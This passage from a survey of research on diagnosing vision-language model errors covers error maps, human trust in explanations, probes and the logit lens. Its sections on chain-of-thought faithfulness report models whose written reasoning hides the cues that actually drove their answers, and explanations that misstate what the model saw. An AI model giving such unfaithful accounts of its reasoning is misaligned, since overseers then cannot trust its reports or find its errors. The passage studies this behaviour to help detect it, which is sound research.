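Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, investigated why attention maps don't help. Their participants' predictions of whether a newer model would succeed were correct 57.18% of the time without the maps and 56.87% with them. People tended to predict success when the map highlighted the part of the photograph that mattered for the question. This rule is sensible, but it failed because the maps were nearly as relevant for wrong answers as for right ones. Their average relevance, measured by correlation with the human maps from Das and colleagues, was 0.31 for wrong answers and 0.32 for right ones.

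In one example, a model was asked "What kind of truck is this?" about a dump truck and answered "pickup". The attention map highlighted the truck, so a person would reasonably have expected the right answer.

Ray and colleagues therefore added an error map, which is supposed to highlight regions that the model is likely to process incorrectly. They trained a second network to predict whether the VQA model would fail. Its inputs are the image features, the question, and the VQA model's attention weights and answer scores. They then applied Grad-CAM to the predicted failure instead of to an answer, so the bright regions are those that raised the predicted chance of failure. For the dump truck, the error map highlighted the truck.

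The researchers tested the error map together with two new attention maps. One came from the attention head whose maps differed most in relevance between right and wrong answers. The other came from a component trained to imitate the human maps.

| What people saw | Correct predictions, all answers | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
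| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Attention map from the selected head, and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Attention map trained on human maps, and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

The paper's abstract gives an expected improvement of 30%, but the gain was only about three percentage points. With the selected head, people foresaw 11 points more of the failures. Their lower accuracy on right answers indicates that this was partly because they had become more suspicious in general, but suspicion doesn't explain the whole increase. Without maps, people predicted failure for 49% of wrong answers and 36% of right ones, a difference of 13 points. With either new combination, the difference was about 20 points.

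It is unclear how much of this came from the error maps, because no group saw a new attention map or an error map alone.

### Helpful maps that are not faithful

Ray and colleagues state that they measured how helpful the maps are, and not how faithful they are to the model's inner workings. Their automatic measure of helpfulness compares a map's average relevance for right and wrong answers:

helpfulness = (relevance when right − relevance when wrong) / standard error of the difference

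Error maps are scored with the sign reversed, because they should highlight the relevant region when the model is wrong. The ordinary attention map scored 0.4 and the error map scored 4.93. Training the attention map on human maps made it look much more sensible, with a relevance of 0.57 for right answers. But its relevance for wrong answers rose to 0.54, and it scored only 2.56.

The researchers then showed that fake maps could score highly. One had the same bright spot in the center of every photograph and scored 2.35, because the model tended to be right when the important objects were in the middle. Another had a central spot when the second network predicted success and a random pattern when it predicted failure. It scored 14.51, far more than any real map, although neither pattern depended on where the VQA model found its evidence.

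A person who learned to read that last map could be right about 70% of the time, which is the second network's accuracy. People with the real error maps were right about 60% of the time, so a plain warning from the second network might have helped them more than the maps. In the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, a small network predicted failures with 81% accuracy without any visual explanation, using only HieCoAtt's probabilities for its 1,000 possible answers.

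None of these predictors identifies the cause of an error. The error map for the dump truck means that the second network associates something about that region with failure. Ray and colleagues suggest poor lighting, a complicated object or a resemblance to other objects as possible reasons. A brighter photograph might fix an error caused by poor lighting but probably not one caused by resemblance, and the map would look the same in either case.

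### Written reasons for an unseen picture

Current models can explain their answers in words, but readers may not be able to check those explanations against the picture. To study this, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked online workers in *Believing without Seeing* to judge LLaVA-1.5's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions. The workers could not see the pictures, and half of the answers were wrong. In one case, the model answered that a photograph was taken at noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building without giving the time on the clock. The correct answer was afternoon.

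The researchers tested whether a quality score would help people recognize such explanations. They had GPT-4o turn each explanation into yes/no questions about visible details and check them against the picture. The share of confirmed details is the explanation's visual fidelity. A second score, contrastiveness, measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with all the options:

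contrastiveness = P(explanation supports the chosen answer) / Σ P(explanation supports each option)

The explanation for "noon" had a visual fidelity of 0.50 and a contrastiveness of 0.57, giving a product of about 0.29. Different groups of 30 people saw the explanation alone, with this product, or with a random number presented as the AI's confidence.

| Shown with the explanation | Correct judgments, leaving out "unsure" | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
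|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Product of the two quality scores | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

Showing people a random number alone cut their acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, apparently by making them more cautious, but they also rejected more right answers. Only the real score clearly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Like the error map, the score depends on a second model checking the first. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions from the same collection correctly and LLaVA-1.5 about 70%, so someone with access to both could ask GPT-4o instead.

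A follow-up experiment tested the effect of explanations more directly by showing seven other groups each answer first without an explanation and then with one. Averaged over the groups, the share of "unsure" responses fell from 71% to 24%. The explanations made people more willing to decide, but the accuracy of the judgments they made hardly changed, going from about 59% to 60%. The two accuracy figures cover different sets of judgments, though, since people probably decided first on the answers they found easiest.

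Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar effect for text-only models in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent. Explanations can mislead AI judges too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found that plausible explanations made 14 models reject wrong VQA answers about 13 points less often on average.

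### Blind and low-vision users

The workers in He and colleagues' study stood in for people who regularly depend on descriptions they can't check. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind or low-vision people who used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks and recorded 551 uses. Participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, although 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. Some of that trust was reasonable, since the app's initial descriptions were highly accurate. But errors such as a wrong address or a dose of 200 mg in place of 100 mg were hard to notice.

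Users may also misjudge the cause of an error. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that they often blamed their own camera alignment or lighting when the model was at fault, because they could not distinguish a bad photograph from a bad prediction. A heat map doesn't help here because blind users can't see it, as *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) points out.

Disagreement between models, presented as text, can help people notice claims that may be wrong. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each described a picture three times. Fifteen blind or low-vision participants then looked for unreliable claims in a single description, in a list of all nine, or in a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed. Participants reported 0.53 unreliable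 claims per picture with a single description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the summary. They rated the descriptions' reliability at 5.78 out of 7 with a single description and 3.93 with the summary.

Their reports were also more accurate with the summary, so they had not just become suspicious of everything. Of the claims they reported as false or unverifiable, 88% really were when they had the summary, compared with 78% when they had a single description. But nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one, and Chen and colleagues chose pictures that were likely to cause disagreement. The method also can't expose an error that every model makes. Such errors exist, since Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to fail the same version of a question.

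### A fault that people had to diagnose

Most of these studies asked people whether an answer was right, but *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) asked them to work out what was wrong with the model. Without telling participants, the researchers gave three older VQA models grayscale pictures. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly in color and incorrectly in grayscale, so the missing color was a known cause of each error. The 160 participants saw the pictures in color, mixed with examples from models that had also received color. Half saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the models' written explanations. For each example, all participants rated the model's abilities from 1 to 5.

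The table gives average ratings for the grayscale examples across the four combinations of model and question collection.

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing colors | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognizing shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognizing materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The rating for color rose along with the ratings for the other abilities. If the explanations had exposed the fault, the color rating should have fallen, or at least stayed low while the others rose. The gap between color and the other abilities did widen slightly, which is weak evidence that the explanations helped a little.

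The explanations often hid the fact that the model could not detect color. When asked about the season in one picture, a model answered "fall" and gave the explanation that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It could guess the green from context because trees are usually green. A reader who saw green trees in the picture would take the explanation as evidence that the model could detect color.

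The design made diagnosis difficult because people rated one example at a time and the examples came from several models. Someone who watched a single model fail on dozens of color questions might have noticed the pattern, as the workers who got feedback on HieCoAtt did.

A model can also be designed to make its errors easier to diagnose. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExVQA, a system that answers questions about scanned documents by drawing a box where it predicts the answer will be, then reading the answer from that box alone. In a test, 17 people reliably distinguished its correct predictions from its incorrect ones and could work out correct answers from the explanations alone. This is easier with a document than with a photograph, since a person can read the words in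 the box. The design also reduces accuracy. On one standard collection, CoExVQA scored 0.43 out of 1, while a conventional model that received more detailed images scored 0.77.

This system's explanation can help locate the fault as well as warn of it. If the box misses the answer, the model looked in the wrong place; otherwise, it misread the answer. On average, the box covered 70% of the answer's location for correct predictions and 13% for incorrect ones, so most of the errors probably began with a misplaced box. An engineer would still have to find out why the model misplaced it.

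## Explanations that the model writes itself

A model's explanation of its own error can be false. In 2018, Janelle Shane tried asking for explanations, for the blog AI Weirdness, from Visual Chatbot, a research demo that answered questions about any picture. When the program couldn't identify the color of something, it answered that it couldn't tell because the photo was black and white, even if the photo was in color. It had apparently learned this explanation along with its other answers, presumably from people who had given it about real black-and-white photos.

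A faithful explanation describes what produced the answer, whether or not it sounds plausible. The chatbot's explanation sounded plausible to anyone who couldn't see the photo, but it was not faithful.

### From justifications to recorded steps

Researchers soon began to train models to justify their answers. VQA-X, a 2018 dataset, contains 42,000 explanations that people wrote for 33,000 question-answer pairs, and VQA-E contains 270,000 that a program generated. According to Kabir and colleagues, both datasets were meant to let people verify that a model hadn't exploited biases in the data. But the standard scores mostly compare a model's wording with a reference explanation, so a model can score well by writing what a person would have written, regardless of how it reached its answer.

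Later models write their reasoning before the answer. This is more promising because the decoder receives its own text as input, so the text can affect the answer. But the decoder still has the question and the visual tokens, so the answer doesn't have to depend on the text. Some recent models crop the image, zoom in or run code as they reason, which leaves a record of actions as well as words.

*Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) distinguishes reasons that match the image from reasons that match the model's behavior. If LLaVA-1.5 called the black hydrant red and explained that hydrants are painted to be visible, the reason would be true but might not have affected the answer.

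### Editing the reasons

If the written steps produce the answer, a mistake in them should often make the answer wrong. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that zoom in on parts of an image as they reason. In one condition, GPT-4o inserted mistakes into the written steps. In the other, the researchers left the written steps unchanged and replaced each zoomed-in crop with one from the wrong place. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two sets of questions about small details in large images.

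| Model and questions | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |

None of the drops from wrong crops was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignored the crops, and blame training that rewarded zooming in but not finding the right place. Another possible explanation is that the text written after each crop, which stayed the same, already contained what the model had found there.

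The effect of editing the text is also hard to interpret, because the text usually names the answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 questions about recolored photographs, with misleading hints in both the picture and the question. They then supplied different texts for the model to continue from.

| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers |
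|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| The model's reasoning with the hints present | 6% |
| Its reasoning without the hints | 60% |
| Only the answer it had given without the hints | 76% |
| Its reasoning without the hints, edited so that it no longer identified the answer | 2% |

The model copied the bare answer all 50 times, including the 12 times that answer was wrong. So when good reasoning appears to correct an answer, the model may only be copying the answer stated in it. The edited reasoning was mostly generic, though, so the experiment doesn't show that detailed visual reasoning would have been useless.

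When a model answers wrongly, most of its explanation may sometimes come after the error, too late to have caused it. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracked the probability of each answer as models wrote their reasoning. Models often favored their final answer before they had written anything or within the first few steps, and later steps more often reinforced this early choice than revised it.

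### Planting a cue

Researchers can also plant a misleading cue, so that they know one cause of the error, and check whether the model's written reasons mention the cue. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) used 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around one option, and others were in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object. They then examined the cases in which a cue had changed the model's answer.

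Models that had not been trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, almost never mentioned the cue. Models that had this training, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mentioned it more often, but they mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of the box.

Some of the cues that influenced models had not been planted. When models classified birds as land birds or water birds, they often gave the background as a reason. When they judged whether celebrities were blond, the person's gender influenced their answers, and many of them mentioned it, but none gave it as a reason. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models cite the cues that seem reasonable to rely on. If so, explanations are most likely to omit the causes that an engineer most needs to know about.

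Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that a model can mention cues more often while also following them more often. They used 50 pictures of colored polygons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had described correctly. After they added marks to the picture that endorsed a wrong color, the model chose that color 44 times and failed to mention the marks in 40 of those cases. When they also added a misleading hint to the question, the model chose the wrong color 49 times but failed to mention either cue in only six cases. The share of these silent errors is

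silent errors = errors that follow the cue × (1 − share of those errors that mention a cue)

The rate of silent errors is 0.88 × (1 − 4/44) = 0.80 with the marks alone and 0.98 × (1 − 43/49) = 0.12 with both cues. Counting only silent errors would therefore make the model seem much more reliable with both cues.

An explanation that mentions one cue can also hide the fact that it leaves out another. Of the 49 errors with both cues, 41 had explanations that didn't mention the marks in the picture, and most of these mentioned only the text hint. In a smaller set of 40 pictures, asking the model to list its evidence and name any cues eliminated the silent errors, but 39 of the 40 answers still followed the cues.

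The researchers also tested three inexpensive closed models with both cues present.

| Model | Task | Answers that followed the cues | Of these, mentioned a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 22 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygon colors | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Recolored photographs | 0 of 48 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 21 | 15 |
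| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygon colors | 15 of 36 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Recolored photographs | 2 of 49 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygon colors | 20 of 42 | 20 |

These samples are small and the procedures differed, so readers can't use the table to rank the models. It does show that a model may mention a cue in one task and not in another. An engineer therefore can't treat a cue's absence from an explanation as evidence that the cue had no effect.

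### Checking the statements against the picture

Someone with the picture can check each visual statement in an explanation without knowing how the model works. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet split the reasoning of four small models into sentences and judge whether those about the picture were true. Its judgments agreed fairly well with those of two people (0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then had each model rewrite the statements that another Claude model flagged as false, and continue from there. The table shows results on MMVP, a benchmark of perception questions.

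| Model | False visual statements | Accuracy | False statements after rewriting | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% | 2.3% | 47.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% | 1.4% | 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% | 3.1% | 37.3% |

The model with the most false statements was the most accurate. If false statements had caused most of the wrong answers, removing them should have raised accuracy a lot, but the change ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 6.6. Some of the remaining errors may involve false statements that both Claude models missed. Even so, a false statement in an explanation is only a possible cause of the error until correcting it is shown to change the answer.

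*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made checking easier by giving 12 models pairs of photographs with known differences, such as a missing object or a changed color. GLM-4.5V noticed that something had changed in 92.5% of the pairs with several differences, but scored only 58.3% on how well its reasoning matched the actual changes. Lv and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but lying". However, noticing that two pictures differ is much easier than describing up to five differences. The model scored about 69% on naming the kinds of change and about 70% on naming the objects, so much of the gap probably comes from differences it never identified.

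### Changing or removing the picture

An explanation that depends on the picture should change when the picture changes. Asadi and colleagues sent questions to leading models without the pictures, and found that the models' visual descriptions were not noticeably different from those they wrote with the pictures. Their text-only model for chest X-ray questions also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from those in the benchmark.

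*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports a similar problem with blank and wrong pictures. A judge compared the responses of ten open models with descriptions of the pictures they had received. Before learning to decline such questions, the models treated the picture as if it supported the question in 45 to 88% of responses, depending on the model. Ben-Levi and colleagues note that nobody can recognize such a response from the text alone when the right picture is present, so they had to compare each one with the model's response without the picture.

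A more specific test changes only the feature the explanation names. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) asked five models 120 questions and had them explain their answers. They then used an image editor to alter a feature the explanation had cited, for example by turning a yellow traffic light green, and repeated the question. A model scored 1 if both its new answer and its new explanation fit the change, and 0 otherwise. Average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

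Gemini's score fell to 0.555 when a different language model planned the edits and judged the results, so the exact numbers mean little. A low score also doesn't prove that the explanation was unfaithful. If a red car and a red stop sign could each produce the answer "red", as in the earlier example, a model could truthfully cite the car and still answer "red" after an editor removed the car.

### More inspection and the same mistake

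Models that crop, measure and run code leave a more detailed record. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 tasks with scientific images, and the company has published some of the recorded runs. In one task, the model had to find protein spot 22 on a gel and read its molecular weight from the vertical axis. The correct range was 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa).

GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it fourfold and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the reference bands, calculated the weight and also answered correctly, in 18 turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 views of the image, with grids, reference lines and labeled pixels, but answered 50–70 kDa.

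Grok's record suggests that it read the position of the annotation instead of the spot, according to Artificial Analysis. In its last annotated view, Grok had circled the printed number "22" and the tip of the arrow pointing to the spot, and its final answer cited both. Claude's measurements put the number at about 53 kDa and the faint spot at about 48.7 kDa. An engineer could test this explanation by moving the number and arrow but not the spot, then rerunning the task.

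Across the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored almost the same (60% versus 59%). This fits with the small gains from extra reasoning on perception questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, though Claude might have done worse without inspection.

A record of actions is more trustworthy than a stated reason in one respect, because the model did make those crops and measurements. They may still have had no effect on the answer, as with the crops that Liu and colleagues replaced. GPT-6 Astra's run contains no measurements, so an engineer has little to check if a model that works this way gets an answer wrong.

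### Failing to see and failing to use

Written reasons still have practical advantages. Anyone can request them from a closed model, and a reader can check them line by line, which isn't possible with a list of neuron activations. They can also contain visible contradictions. In one example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such contradictions were more common when a cue favored the wrong answer, so they are a useful warning even if the text never mentions the cue. But companies don't always release the full reasoning. OpenAI provided only a summary for o4-mini, and the researchers had to prompt Gemini to repeat its reasoning in its final answer.

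Suppose a model writes about the red traffic light, "The signal for cars is green, so the cars may go." A reader can tell that the mistake is in the first half, not in the traffic rule. But the false half repeats the wrong answer, so it could come from a representation failure or a utilization failure. Rahimiakbar and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the marks in their pictures. They can't tell from their counts whether a model failed to detect the marks or detected them and didn't report them.

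Lv and colleagues try to separate these cases with attention maps. If the map is dark where the pictures differ, they call the error perceptual blindness. If it is bright there but the description is wrong, they attribute the error to a gap between perception and reasoning. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a bright spot doesn't show what the visual tokens there contained.

A true statement can be more informative than a false one. If the model correctly writes that the top lamp is lit but then answers "green", the information it needed probably reached the decoder, and the error came later. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes this kind of failure, where a model perceives evidence correctly but then drops or contradicts it. To rule out a lucky guess, the engineer can edit the picture so that a different lamp is lit and check whether the statement changes to match.

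## Tests of whether the needed information is inside the model

When a model calls a red traffic light green, edited pictures and written explanations often don't show whether the color reached the language decoder. An engineer who can download the model can search its internal numbers for the color. Those numbers are unlabeled, so researchers mostly use two tools to interpret them, the probe and the logit lens.

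### Two ways to read internal numbers

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read one piece of information from a model's internal numbers. To build one for traffic lights, the engineer would run photographs of red, yellow and green lights through the model and save the visual tokens that cover each light at one layer. Averaging these tokens gives a list h of 4,096 numbers per photograph. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

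P(color) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here A is a table with a row of 4,096 weights for each color, and b has one number per color. Training changes A and b but not the model. If the probe then predicts the right color for new photographs, the color is readable at that layer. The engineer can then apply the probe to the photograph that the model got wrong. If it predicts "red", the error looks like a utilization failure. Otherwise, either the color is missing or the probe can't read it.

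The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, needs no training. A decoder normally scores the words in its vocabulary only after the last layer, and the logit lens applies the same scoring step to an earlier layer. For a visual token, this ranks the whole vocabulary. Veikherman and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a plate in LLaVA-1.6. The tokens on the plate produce nothing recognizable in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. For a hat and a bowl, the right noun already ranks first in the earliest layers.

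The logit lens can only find information that a word can express and that is in a form the scoring step can use. A probe can find anything people can label, but this flexibility makes its results easier to misread.

### Encoders that beat the full model

If a vision encoder contains the information for a task, a model built on it should be able to do the task. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hidden in plain sight* by comparing four encoders with full models built on them, across six visual tasks. The encoders included CLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. Other researchers had already built the full models by connecting each encoder, left unchanged, to the language model Vicuna through a trained adapter.

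An encoder can't take a question, so the researchers wrote a procedure for each task. In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and another has four, and the answer is the point whose patch has the most similar list of numbers:

similarity(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (|x| |y|)

|x| is the square root of the sum of the squares of x. Only the depth task required extra training, for a small network that estimates distances from the encoder's output. The table gives the results for CLIP.

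| Task | Guessing | CLIP alone | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two photographs of one scene | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Match the same part of two similar things | 25% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Choose the object nearer the camera | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match an art style | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
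| Find the odd object among three or four | 25–33% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

On four of the six tasks, the full model did about as well with a blank picture as with the real one. DINOv2's accuracy fell even more on the first task, from 81.9% alone to 17.0% inside a full model. Three widely used open models, whose makers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model, also did worse than their encoders did alone.

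The comparison favors the encoders, because the researchers had already turned each question into a procedure for them, whereas the full models might have failed because they misunderstood the question. To test this, Fu and colleagues put up to ten trainable tokens before the question and trained them on 1,000 examples, which helped only a little. The matching and art-style procedures also kept working on the visual tokens through the adapter and nearly all of the decoder's layers. Fu and colleagues then trained the encoder, the adapter and the decoder separately on 5,000 examples, with the same number of adjustable weights each time. Training the decoder brought the largest improvement on most tasks.

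This is good evidence that the decoder was the weak point, but it may have been weak because it had never learned to compare two patches, which naming the color of a traffic light doesn't require. CLIP alone barely beat guessing at matching parts by function, so a better encoder would probably help with that task.

Other studies disagree about how much information is lost on the way to the decoder. In *CueClash* (2026), linear probes at the decoder's input in two small Qwen3-VL models explained 86% of the variation in depth, although the maps the models drew of the scenes lost much of this information. But *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that on several tasks, the decoder contained less visual information than an encoder of the same type that had not been trained as part of a VLM.

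### A probe for color, material and shape

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how many errors are utilization failures. They used 6,074 crowded photographs in which people had outlined the objects and labeled their attributes. LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions such as "What is the color of the car?" by choosing from 11 colors, 15 materials or 5 shapes. LLaVA got about 39% of the questions wrong.

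A right answer requires the model to find the car and to represent its color. The researchers' probe, VELens (Visual Evidence Lens), therefore counts the evidence as present only if it detects both. For the color, it applies the logit lens to each visual token on the car and calculates

score = competing words that rank below the right word / all competing words

Suppose the car is yellow, and at one token the best-ranked spelling of "yellow" is 300th in the vocabulary. If 36 of the 40 spellings of the other ten colors rank lower, the score is 0.9. Averaging over the tokens on the car gives one score per layer, or 32 in LLaVA. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the human labels to predict from these scores whether the color is present. It weights and adds the scores, then converts the total into a probability.

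Attention worked better than the logit lens for finding the car. This version of the probe measures how much attention goes from the word "car" in the question to patches inside and outside the car's outline. Combining the two gave a ROC-AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. ROC-AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random case with the attribute above a random case without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

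VELens detected the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. By this estimate, most of the errors were utilization failures.

Some of these utilization failures may have been disagreements about words. The researchers merged the original labels into broad classes to get short lists of options. "Beige" became white, "silver" became gray, and "octagonal" became triangular. A model that called an octagonal sign round would have been wrong because the expected answer was "triangular". The probe learned from the same labels, so it could detect "triangular" in the sign, and the model's answer would then count as a utilization failure.

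### Bounds for an imperfect probe

The probe makes mistakes, so the true share of utilization failures could be higher or lower than the estimate. Veikherman and colleagues prove bounds on it by editing the picture in ways that should not change the right answer. One edit highlights the object by blurring everything else, and the other adds noise to the object. Three shares of the model's errors enter the formula:

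- d is the share in which the probe detects the evidence in the original picture.
- d₊ is the share in which it detects the evidence after highlighting.
- m₋ is the share in which it misses the evidence after the noise.

The theorem assumes that the probe detects the evidence in the original picture at a rate of at least d₊ when the evidence is in the model, and does not detect it at a rate of at least m₋ when the evidence is absent.

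Let μ be the true share of utilization failures. The evidence is absent in a share 1 − μ of the errors, and the probe misses at least m₋ of those. Its total share of misses, 1 − d, must therefore be at least m₋(1 − μ). By the same reasoning, d must be at least d₊μ. Rearranging gives

1 − (1 − d) / m₋ ≤ μ ≤ d / d₊

Suppose the probe detects the evidence in 80% of errors. When someone highlights the object, the probe detects the evidence in 95% of cases, and when someone blurs the object, it misses the evidence in 90%. The share of errors in which the model contains the evidence then has a lower bound of 1 − 0.20/0.90, or 77.8%, and an upper bound of 0.80/0.95, or 84.2%.

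For the real models, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bounds are less useful because highlighting hardly changed the detection rate, which rose from 86.5% to 88.8% in LLaVA.

The lower bound depends on how often the probe detects evidence that isn't there. Suppose the encoder lost the color of a yellow banana, and the model answered "green". "Yellow" might still rank highly in the visual tokens because bananas are usually yellow, and the probe would count this association as visual evidence. Heavy noise obscures the banana as well as its color, which weakens the association. The false detection rate estimated from the noisy pictures could therefore be too low, making the lower bound too high.

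The main conclusion can still hold despite some of this. The lower bound stays above 50% as long as the probe correctly detects nothing in more than 2(1 − d) of the cases where the evidence is absent, which is 31% for LLaVA and 60% for Qwen. The claim that most errors are utilization failures is therefore more secure for LLaVA than for Qwen. Turning the pictures gray would further test the color questions. A gray banana is still recognizable, so a probe that still detected "yellow" would be picking up the association between bananas and yellow.

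### Boosting attention to the object

If the decoder has the evidence but isn't using it, increasing its attention to the right visual tokens should correct some errors. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by adding 2 to the attention scores of the tokens on the object, in every head and layer, before the softmax. This multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by e², or about 7.4. It corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had detected the evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also made 4.74% of the previously correct answers wrong.

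The diagnosis predicts this difference, but the test doesn't show why about three quarters of the errors with evidence stayed wrong. A language prior may have been too strong, or the decoder may have been unable to use the evidence in the form it had. The difference may also have arisen because errors with evidence were closer calls that any disturbance could reverse. Boosting attention to some other part of the picture would have tested that.

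The study covers three attributes and two modest-sized models, and someone has to mark the object in each picture. VELens does not yet handle counting or spatial relations, which require more than detecting each object separately. In *Humanity's First Exam*, miscounted objects and misjudged positions, directions and paths made up more than half of the wrong answers, so the 84.4% can't be applied to leading models' errors in general.

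### Counts that are readable early and matter late

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested counting in Qwen2.5-VL at two sizes and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using altered pictures from Vo and colleagues, such as an ostrich with three legs. At every layer, they trained a probe to read a count between 1 and 9 from the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. They trained the probes on about 20,000 ordinary photographs whose objects the model had counted correctly.

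The researchers then looked at errors in which the Qwen models gave the usual count. In 49.8% of these errors in the smaller model and 62.5% in the larger one, the probe gave the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer where the probe was generally accurate. The usual count overtook the true count in later layers.

Counting a success at any of several layers can overstate how often the model has the information, because the probabilities can vary widely from layer to layer and one may pass 50% by chance. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer with one part of the data and testing it on another.

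To find out when the count starts to matter, Zhou and colleagues compared 197 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. For each pair, they measured how far the alteration moved the probe toward the new count (u) and how far it moved the model's output (M):

u = probe margin for altered picture − probe margin for ordinary picture

M = output margin for altered picture − output margin for ordinary picture

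Each margin is the score for the new count minus the score for the usual one. In the smaller Qwen model, u hardly predicted M in the middle third of the layers, where an increase of one standard deviation in u went with an increase of only 0.123 in M. In the last third, the increase in M was 0.876. The link was also strongest in the late layers of the other two models. Part of this result was inevitable, because the last token's numbers after the final layer fully determine the first word of the answer.

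The researchers also copied the last token's internal values in the smaller Qwen model from the run with the altered picture into the run with the ordinary picture, one layer at a time. Copying them in the middle layers had little effect. The average effect on the output margin jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 and reached 0.301, the full average effect of the alteration, at the final layer. This full effect multiplies the odds of the new count against the usual one by only about 1.35, so the third leg barely influenced the output.

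The information in the middle layers may have been important despite the weak effect there, because the visual tokens still came from the ordinary picture and later layers could draw the usual count from them again. The jump at layer 27 came almost entirely from attention, which suggests that much of the relevant information was in other tokens until then.

### Answers that survive heavy blur

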